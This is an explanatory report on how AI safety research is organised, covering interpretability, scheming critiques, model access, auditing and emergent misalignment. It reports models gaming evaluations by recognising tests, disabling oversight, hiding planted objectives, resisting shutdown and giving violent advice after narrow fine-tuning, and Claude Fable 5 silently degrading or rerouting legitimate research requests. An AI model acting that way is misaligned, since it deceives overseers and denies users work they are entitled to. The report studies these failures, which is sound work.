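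## Did shared agendas focus the field or narrow it?

METR's time horizon is a shared tool as well as a fast one, because other people can use the results without building their own test. Sharing also has a risk, as the March correction showed, because one mistake distorted the picture of the strongest models for everyone who used the results. Defenders of outside research think shared agendas let a small field concentrate its effort, while critics think the field has concentrated on too few ideas.

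### Teams built around a missing tool

A general model for pooled research comes from other sciences. In 2021 Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up "focused research organisations". Each is a nonprofit start-up with 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years to build a tool or dataset that other scientists need. E11 Bio, for example, is trying to make mapping a brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

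According to Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, universities generally don't supply the engineering teams for such projects, and investors have little reason to pay for a tool that everyone can use. One of their organisations develops Lean, software in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Other people can build on a theorem proved in Lean without trusting its author. Lean also helped Google DeepMind's AI programs reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

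Marblestone and colleagues are promoting their own model, but they make fairly modest claims for it. They think most research should stay where it is, and estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps that suit the model. Many early proposals included precise targets for years ahead, but these proved very hard to choose, so teams now revise their near-term goals several times a year and set points at which they may abandon the project.

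Some AI safety organisations, such as METR and Redwood, are about this size in staff or budget. But the staff of a focused research organisation know what they are supposed to build and roughly when they should finish. Both are much harder to specify for an agenda like "understand what happens inside a neural network", so Lean's success is weak evidence about whether hundreds of people should work on that.

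### The rise of mechanistic interpretability

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to work on image-recognition models. Chris Olah led much of this work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, where his team turned to language models. The most ambitious version of the agenda is to reverse-engineer a model completely, working out what each component does.

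A model's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The field's most popular remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network trained to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few "latents" from a very large set. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

Training these autoencoders is expensive, so sharing them saves a lot of work. Google DeepMind released a collection called Gemma Scope for its open-weight Gemma models. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can type in a sentence and see which latents activate. Researchers also shared their tests. When one group devised a way to check whether autoencoders helped remove knowledge from a model, others added it to a common benchmark.

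The agenda spread quickly. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Universities joined in. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and Harvard, MIT and King's College London.

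### A simpler method wins

In March 2025 DeepMind's team reported disappointing results from a test of its main tool, autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's internal activity. The task was to detect prompts from users who meant harm, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that were new to the detector.

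The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on one latent couldn't fit its training examples. A detector based on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe.

The autoencoders did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods do about as well at spotting such flaws. Nanda co-wrote that paper with Max Tegmark of MIT and others. Smith and colleagues paused their fundamental research on autoencoders and guessed that the field had somewhat overinvested in them, though they still expected the tool to be useful for exploring puzzling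 behaviour.

By the end of the year the team had also dropped complete reverse-engineering as its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its members admitted they had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. They had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity and how few latents the autoencoders needed. Those scores improved, but nobody knew how much an improvement mattered. The team now wants researchers to begin with a practical task and try the simplest method on it.

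Nanda (2025) drew on an example from Anthropic in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this method, which takes far fewer resources.

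Much of the field had therefore adopted a resource-intensive tool before establishing that it worked better than one that needed fewer resources. One would expect this kind of mistake from a shared agenda, because each group can take the others' enthusiasm as evidence. But the people who had worked most on autoencoders also ran some of the tests that exposed the weakness, and they changed direction within months. A more scattered field might have wasted less effort on autoencoders but taken longer to find their flaws.

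### Misguided from the start?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thinks the problem extends well beyond one tool. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, its developers could presumably have built something far simpler. A short explanation would also probably leave out the rare cases where a model is most likely to be dangerous.

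The essay, published in AI Frontiers, also reviews a decade of disappointments. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent". They want the field's attention to depend on results, not on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

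Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued the opposite a month earlier, saying he hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. He also thought interpretability could help scientists understand the patterns that AI finds in DNA and protein data. DeepMind's team defends the work more cautiously, accepting that complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach but pointing to useful partial successes, such as finding a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

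Hendrycks favours a rival agenda, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, and his group has developed methods for it. Still, the evidence since his essay has tended to support him. The probe that beat autoencoders and the pattern that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 both look more like representation engineering than like a circuit diagram. But "roughly nonexistent" now seems too harsh, because subtracting that pattern repaired a safety test that had stopped working.

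His explanation for the agenda's popularity is harder to assess. DeepMind competes with Anthropic and had no obvious reason to defer to its leaders, yet it invested heavily in the agenda too. Mechanistic interpretability made up only about a quarter of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, so it hadn't crowded out everything else.

### A second community with the same questions

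*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a different problem. Academics who study how computers process language already had an interpretability community, and the mechanistic researchers formed a separate one. The two had trouble agreeing on what "mechanistic" meant. In its strictest sense, the word requires a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, but people also use it for any study of a model's internals, for the newer community itself, or for all interpretability research.

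When the groups met, many language researchers complained that the newcomers were "rediscovering" methods that academics had already refined. The newcomers answered that they were looking for more detailed explanations of how a model works, and that these gave deeper insight into its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* gives probing as an example of the overlap, a method that existed long before mechanistic interpretability but that people now often count as part of it.

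Probing is also the method that beat autoencoders in DeepMind's test. The newcomers had probably heard of it, since Smith and colleagues describe it as a common and effective baseline. But if more of them had published where language researchers review papers, a referee might well have asked for the comparison sooner. The split seems to have harmed the field beyond causing some duplicated papers and missing citations.

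### Anthropic's 2026 results

In July 2026 Anthropic's interpretability researchers published their most striking evidence that a reader of a model's internals can learn things its answers don't reveal. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it ever does. For each layer of the model, they calculated

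J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Here h is the model's activity in that layer at one point in a text, and h_final is its activity in the last layer at that point or later. The derivative measures how much a small change to h changes h_final. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts to leave only effects that hold in many contexts. To read new activity, they multiply it by J and then apply the step the model normally uses to turn last-layer activity into words. This gives a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to use.

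Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists words that correspond to activity inside a model. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 fabricated search results, the list included words such as "fake" and "injection", even when the model's answer didn't. During some safety tests the list included "fictional", and removing the corresponding activity could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. The paper compares these concepts to the part of human thought that people can describe and deliberately reason with.

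The lens works only for concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It shows what a model is representing, but not how the model worked it out. So the result is a good argument for having kept an interpretability team, but it is only a small step toward complete reverse-engineering.

### Rivals checking each other

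*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outsiders Anthropic invited, including Nanda. He repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and believed the main claims, though not every detail about the structure Anthropic described. He expected the lens to miss important things and produce false positives, but still wanted to use it when auditing DeepMind's Gemini models. Anthropic chose the commentators, which is a reason for some caution. But Nanda was not an easy person to convince, since he works for a competitor and, according to Wiblin, considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

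OpenAI and Anthropic pooled their work more directly in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Neither company gains by flattering a competitor, and one team's test may expose a fault the other never thought to look for. But a company that knows its rival is testing its models at the same time may soften its criticism. And if both teams share a mistaken assumption about what misbehaviour looks like, swapping models won't reveal it. Some critics think shared assumptions have already misled research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

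### Scheming models and talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000. By 1978 many researchers expected to be able to talk to apes soon.

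Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they hoped to see. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace's colleagues had lived with their animals, collected impressive anecdotes and rarely asked whether an ape might be making signs only until it got a treat. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his findings.

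Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, which the researchers described as scheming. Another possible explanation is that it was obeying a strongly worded instruction. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with milder wording and see how often the model still disabled the mechanism.

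The critics also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. If a model deceives people when told to, that doesn't show it will deceive anyone in ordinary use. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that a small, overlapping group of authors from a tight-knit community writes most of the papers, and that people who are sincerely worried about AI may read too much into alarming behaviour.

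Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. Models often exploit badly specified goals, and their training data are full of humans deceiving one another. AI agents also set themselves intermediate goals that nobody asked for.

Researchers who study scheming can reasonably defend some of their anecdotes. A single case can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, and waiting for a perfect experiment could mean developers hear about it too late. Neither point justifies calling the behaviour scheming or suggesting that it is common.

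Some research on hidden aims also has the safeguards that Terrace's colleagues lacked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a secret goal and another group, which didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. Because the first group knew the goal, everyone could check whether an investigator had only imagined one. DeepMind's team has also looked for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from resisting shutdown, which can help distinguish self-preservation from confusion about instructions. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment measured how often a behavior occurred instead of relying on an anecdote.

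The comparison with apes is a strong objection to particular papers but a weaker one to the whole agenda. The closeness of the community probably made loose claims easier to publish. But many of the remedies are ordinary practices, such as control conditions and blinded investigators, that researchers can adopt without moving to a university.

### A small circle of funders

Donors may have encouraged the field to settle on a few topics. Transformer argues that the field's funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings and share social circles, so a handful of ideas can dominate its priorities. Donors with ties to effective altruism fund many of the nonprofits, as well as training programmes such as MATS and ARENA. Their preferences can influence newcomers before they have chosen a subject, because trainees usually work on something a mentor already knows. This matters more as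 the programmes grow, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

The Alignment Forum, a website where many of these researchers publish and discuss their work, has a similar filter. Newcomers have to gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on its sister site, LessWrong, and a job in alignment isn't enough to get in. This keeps the discussion well informed, but it must also discourage people who think the members have chosen the wrong problems.

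All this suggests that the field has probably narrowed, but not by how much. Researchers may also have chosen mechanistic interpretability or scheming because these subjects seemed the most promising, and donors may have independently agreed. Telling these explanations apart would require a list of the proposals that donors rejected. The clearer danger is that so many groups depend on Coefficient Giving's judgment. If it is wrong about a topic, nonprofits, university groups and trainees may all spend years on that topic, and if it changes its mind, they may lose their funding at the same time.

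### Academic fashions

Universities follow fashions too, although one might expect their research to be more varied because they have more funders and departments. Terrace was a professor when he joined the enthusiasm for talking apes, and academics have joined the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Saphra and Wiegreffe joke that academics joined because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

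For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 70% of them academics, and interviewed 17. They asked about research with human participants, such as experiments on how people use AI. Researchers in every discipline valued these methods more than they used them. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another couldn't run a $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a major grant.

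Supervisors also discouraged it. One doctoral student, whose adviser "just wants to improve on the benchmarks and achieve AGI", planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another worried that studying people would damage her standing among theorists. Technical researchers were the least likely to work with other disciplines. The survey recruited mainly through one conference, and people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in such research than most. Still, these accounts suggest that supervisors can narrow students' choices as much as donors can.

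Bo and colleagues see a precedent in explainable AI, where researchers built methods on the assumption that people work better with an AI system if they can see the reasons for its decisions. Later experiments found that explanations could lead people to rely too much on the system and make worse decisions. The assumption was attractive and easy to turn into papers, much like the belief that a sparser autoencoder must be more useful.

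Academics may still vary more as a group than their individual departments suggest. The language researchers had refined their own methods before mechanistic interpretability became popular, and DeepMind later needed one of those methods. Liang and colleagues also found that academic teams combined ideas in more unusual ways, which is consistent with this. But their data end before most of today's safety nonprofits existed, so they can't show whether university safety groups are now more adventurous than Redwood or Apollo.

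## How much does safety research need access to frontier models?

Researchers at a university or nonprofit may choose an unusual topic and then find they can't study it because companies own the most capable models. Less than a decade ago, according to Transformer, training a language model took only a handful of GPUs, so academics could build the models they wanted to study. Most academics now depend on models that companies release. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing. Of the 50 papers whose authors all worked at universities or government institutes, 43 used a pre-trained model, and companies had made nearly all such models.

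This dependence doesn't necessarily hold research back. In the same sample, those academic teams wrote 11 of the 17 papers that analysed existing models or methods. This kind of research is fairly cheap and close to what many safety researchers do. How much an outsider loses depends on the question and how much of the model they have to see to answer it.

### Sorting questions by access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes between kinds of access to a model. An API gives "black-box" access, while open weights give "white-box" access, which lets researchers examine the activity inside the model and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its training data or the results of internal tests. A company employee with full internal access has all of these.

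Here are some common safety questions with the least access that would allow a reasonable answer:

| Question | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| How often does this model give dangerous advice? | API access |
| Does it behave differently after a hint that nobody is watching? | API access |
| Does training a model on one kind of bad example change its behaviour elsewhere? | A company's fine-tuning service, or open weights |
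| Which internal patterns produce a behaviour, and does suppressing them stop it? | Open weights |
| Can safety training remove a hidden aim that researchers planted? | Open weights |
| Which training data caused this closed model's behaviour, and when did it begin? | Internal access |
| Is an unreleased model safe enough to release? | Internal access |

Researchers can study a question about models in general on any model they can inspect, but to answer a question about one company's closed model, they need that model. For example, open weights might be enough to study how deception arises, but researchers would need much more access to learn whether a particular company's next model is deceptive.

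The table gives the minimum access needed, and more access can reveal that an easy answer was wrong. Someone with only API access, for example, would have had trouble discovering that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested. Most third-party evaluators have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers this level suitable mainly for minor updates and low-risk models.

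### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran an experiment that compared people with different kinds of access to a model. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human. Reward models have biases, giving high scores to some features of an answer that people don't want. One group at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit these biases, then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who didn't know the model's objective tried to discover it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

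Three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed.

This is good evidence that outsiders can miss something important, but there were only four teams, and the one that failed may have been unlucky or less skilled. The training data may also have been unusually revealing. A later group, who say the experiment inspired their method, planted behaviours in models by training them on documents that described those behaviours. If Marks's group did something similar, an auditor with the data could find the objective more or less written down. A model that picked up an unintended aim might have no such documents in its training data.

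If auditors need training data, open weights would not have been enough for the fourth team, because they often come without the data. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the test model from Anthropic's experiment, along with datasets, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. University groups can now practise on much the same problem.

A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), produced less favourable results for interpretability tools. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the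 hidden behaviour. The agent repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without examining the target's internals. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did worse. On the models where they helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model, and trying to make the targets more honest by changing their internal activity lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

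The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from Anthropic's strongest model, so the experiment may understate the value of access beyond an API. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, and a human expert might have made more of it. The best tool's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had been trained more rigorously not to confess. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so the results are compatible with those of Marks's group. Together, the two experiments suggest that information about how a company trained a model may help an auditor more than a view of its internals.

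### Emergent misalignment, from outside and inside

An auditor has to investigate one particular model. Research on emergent misalignment started from a more general question, and outsiders did much better at it. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model behaves badly in general after narrow training on one kind of bad example. Betley and others, who worked at a nonprofit and several universities, discovered it in 2025 without seeing the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the main model they studied. They used a commercial service in which a customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can then prompt the altered copy.

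Their examples were 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The altered model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 20% of cases, while the original gave none, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*. When a user complained about a husband, the model suggested having him killed. When a researcher asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humans, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts. Betley's group also found the effect in open-weight models.

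Betley's group made a major discovery using fine-tuning and prompting, which Bagchi described in Communications of the ACM as the only methods left to academics. OpenAI's staff had far more access and could have run the experiment, but apparently hadn't, since the OpenAI researchers who followed it up credit Betley's group with finding the effect.

In that follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on part of the model's original training data. They measured how much each latent's average activity rose after the bad training and picked out 1,000 candidates. They then strengthened each candidate in the ordinary GPT-4o to see whether the model started to misbehave, and narrowed the list to ten.

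The most powerful of the ten normally responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. The researchers think a model learns many characters, including villains, from its original training text, and that training it on bad answers makes the villains more active because they are likely to give such answers. The model then behaves like a villain on other subjects too.

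Their most useful result was an early warning. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, and their tests began to detect misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona latent was already clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad. Somebody running the same tests through an API would have missed this warning. The repair they found needed much less access. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and any customer of the fine-tuning service could have tried that.

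OpenAI's team also had models that outsiders couldn't get. They found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model, o3-mini, that they had rewarded for wrong answers. In the process, they discovered that the version without safety training would sometimes recommend suicide to users who hadn't mentioned it. OpenAI hadn't known about this, and nobody outside could have found it because OpenAI used the model only for internal evaluations.

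It is less clear that explaining the effect required GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues mention that Soligo and others were investigating the mechanism at the same time, and that Turner and others had produced misaligned answers 40% of the time in models with as few as 14 billion parameters. Many university groups can work with models that small. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested the explanation on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They too found latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation that became more active after bad training. Strengthening single latents made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

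To find out where the villains came from, the Bonn group then searched a million web documents from a public collection of training text. The latents responded to stories about villainous characters and domination, but training a model on those documents didn't reliably make it misaligned. Training it on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. This result is somewhat more reassuring about stories on the web than about the artificial examples that developers use to train chatbots.

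So outsiders found the effect, OpenAI explained it in a commercial model, and academics checked the explanation elsewhere and traced its likely source. Internal access probably brought the explanation forward, by 14 months counting only the Bonn paper and by much less counting work already under way in 2025. OpenAI's study also gives some support to sparse autoencoders, which had disappointed DeepMind's team a few months earlier. Wang and colleagues made faster progress with sparse autoencoders than with simpler methods, though they call the case relatively straightforward because the misbehaviour was already known and easy to trigger.

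### How far behind are open models?

Emergent misalignment occurs in small models, so researchers lose little by studying it in open-weight ones. Other dangerous behaviours may appear only in the most capable models, and the further open-weight models lag behind those, the less useful they are for studying such behaviours.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the most recent date on which no available model was significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples Epoch drew to allow for uncertainty in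 the scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Months are hard to interpret on their own, but one can convert them into the length of the tasks that models can do. METR's January figures had time horizons doubling roughly every three and a half months. If open models follow the same path as closed ones, only later, then

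ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

where the ratio is the frontier model's time horizon divided by the open model's. A lag of four months is 1.14 doublings, which gives a ratio of 2.2. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours, so the best open model available at the same time would manage tasks of about five and a half hours.

Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag is probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies sometimes don't release their best models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate it, because testers often use outside firms to host the open models, and these firms may run them badly. Later estimates on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to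 seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Lag | Basis | Doublings | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's main estimate | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | Epoch AI's stricter test | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 7 months | Furniture assembly, and the upper figure for cyber | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 months | Main estimate, doubled for private benchmarks | 2.3 | 4.9 |

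This calculation is fairly weak. It combines a lag from an index of many benchmarks with a doubling time from METR's software tasks, and open models may be further behind on long tasks than on short exam questions. The error bars on METR's estimates are also about as large as the gap in the first row.

The calculation also applies to the best open model, which researchers don't necessarily use. The strongest open models are expensive to run, and many academics have only a few GPUs. Even *AuditBench*, a paper with links to Anthropic, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For many safety papers, the gap between the model in the experiment and the frontier must be much more than four months.

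How much this harms the research again depends on the question. If a new kind of deception appears in a frontier model in January and researchers want to know how it works, they might have to wait until May or later for an open model that does the same thing. They can still study it eventually, provided developers keep releasing strong open models. But an answer in May would come too late to help decide whether the company should release the January model.

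### Unequal access inside companies

Access varies so much within companies that people who leave a university for one don't automatically get what Wang's team had. A fair comparison would therefore be between particular teams. Wang's team could use GPT-4o's training data, internal activity and unreleased versions. Another safety researcher in the same industry might have little more than a faster connection to the public API.

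Permission to use a model is also of limited use without the computing power to experiment on it. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its short-lived alignment team, and people dispute how much the team received. If it received much less, some of its members may have been able to run fewer experiments than researchers at a well-funded nonprofit with an open-weight model and rented GPUs. Safety staff at other companies, or at OpenAI now, may be in a different position, but a job offer from a company is poor evidence of access unless it is specific about models and computing power.

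### AI systems as alignment researchers

Most people who argue about access think of a frontier model as something to study. Researchers can now also use one to do part of the research, which could make access valuable even for questions they can answer by studying an open model.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes AI agents that propose training methods and data to improve another model's scores on several safety benchmarks without much loss of general ability. The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

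For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best methods. Giving the agents the humans' ideas as a starting point didn't improve the results.

Eight hours is a short time for research, and the humans had to produce "one-shot" methods, which presumably means they couldn't revise them as results came in. Comparing the agents' best methods with the humans' also favours the agents if they made many more attempts. The result is still impressive, because an organisation can run agents all night but not 28 experienced researchers.

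The title's word "well-characterized" is an important limit. Public benchmarks already measure all ten failures, so an agent can tell when it is making progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment also includes important "fuzzy" tasks that have no such measure and whose results are hard to check, and that AI agents could produce convincing research on them with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then believe it had aligned its next model when it hadn't, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage anything.

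If automated research works, it will probably widen the gap between companies and universities. Company staff may be able to use the strongest agents before anyone else, and with more computing power. A professor can rent similar agents through an API once the company releases them, but the company decides what the agents may do. Access to these agents might help a small group more than a large one, because small groups are short of engineers.

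### Losing Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a restricted version of its more dangerous model, Mythos 5. Researchers soon noticed that Fable 5 gave poor answers to certain requests, or passed them to a weaker model without telling users. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, the affected tasks included training competing language models, debugging AI code and improving the design of neural networks. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this in the model's documentation. After complaints, the company apologised and promised to tell users when the model refused or rerouted a request, but it kept the restrictions.

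Anthropic was trying to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival models, but a safety researcher may look much like a competitor, since both fine-tune models and debug training code. An open refusal would have delayed the researcher a little, while a silent switch to a weaker model could have spoiled an experiment, because the researcher would have reported results for Fable 5 that came partly from the weaker model.

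On June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, according to Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Moon (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

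*Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Scientists who used it for research had been without it for 19 days, about 15% of the 123 days a typical project took in Hao and colleagues' survey. Most could probably have switched to another model or waited.

The changes to the model may have done more damage than the wait. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which Anthropic warned might block some legitimate coding tasks. BridgeMind, a group that runs benchmarks, repeated its tests and said the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter kept passing tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those scores. If they are roughly right, a scientist who ran half an experiment in early June and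 half in July used two quite different tools.

A group that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using that same model, though it would have been weaker than a frontier model. Working at Anthropic would not necessarily have protected a researcher's access, since the directive explicitly covered the company's foreign employees.

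## Can researchers outside universities act as a check on AI companies?

For most scientists, losing Fable 5 for 19 days meant losing a tool. A company's control over access matters more to a researcher who wants to test the company's safety claims, because the company decides whether its critic can see the evidence. Her independence therefore depends on access as well as on who pays her, though people who ask about it often mean only whether the company pays her.

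Besides money, independence depends on who appoints and can dismiss the checkers, what they can see and whether the company can withdraw that access, and who decides what they publish. Personal ties matter too, since someone may go easy on a former colleague or a likely future employer. Checkers are often independent in some of these ways but not others. METR, for example, accepts no payment from AI companies but can't enter one without an invitation.

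### Publishing from inside a company

A company's safety researchers depend on it for their jobs and the models they study, and how much it lets them publish is an open question. At least two former OpenAI employees have complained, including the one who told Transformer about the company's review of safety papers. In December 2025 Wired reported that another, the economist Tom Cunningham, had left after warning colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. Cunningham now works at METR.

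Google DeepMind delays publishing papers on generative AI for six months if it considers them strategically important, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If the employee is right, DeepMind has kept the public from seeing unfavorable findings about a competitor's product as well as its own.

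A six-month embargo is milder than a refusal, but it is longer than open-weight models' average lag behind the best closed ones, so a delayed paper may describe a model that is no longer near the frontier.

AI companies publish some awkward results, such as Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising that it was being tested. But outsiders can't count the papers that companies hold back, so a few frank ones are weak evidence of how strictly they review research before publication.

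### Three dismissals at OpenAI

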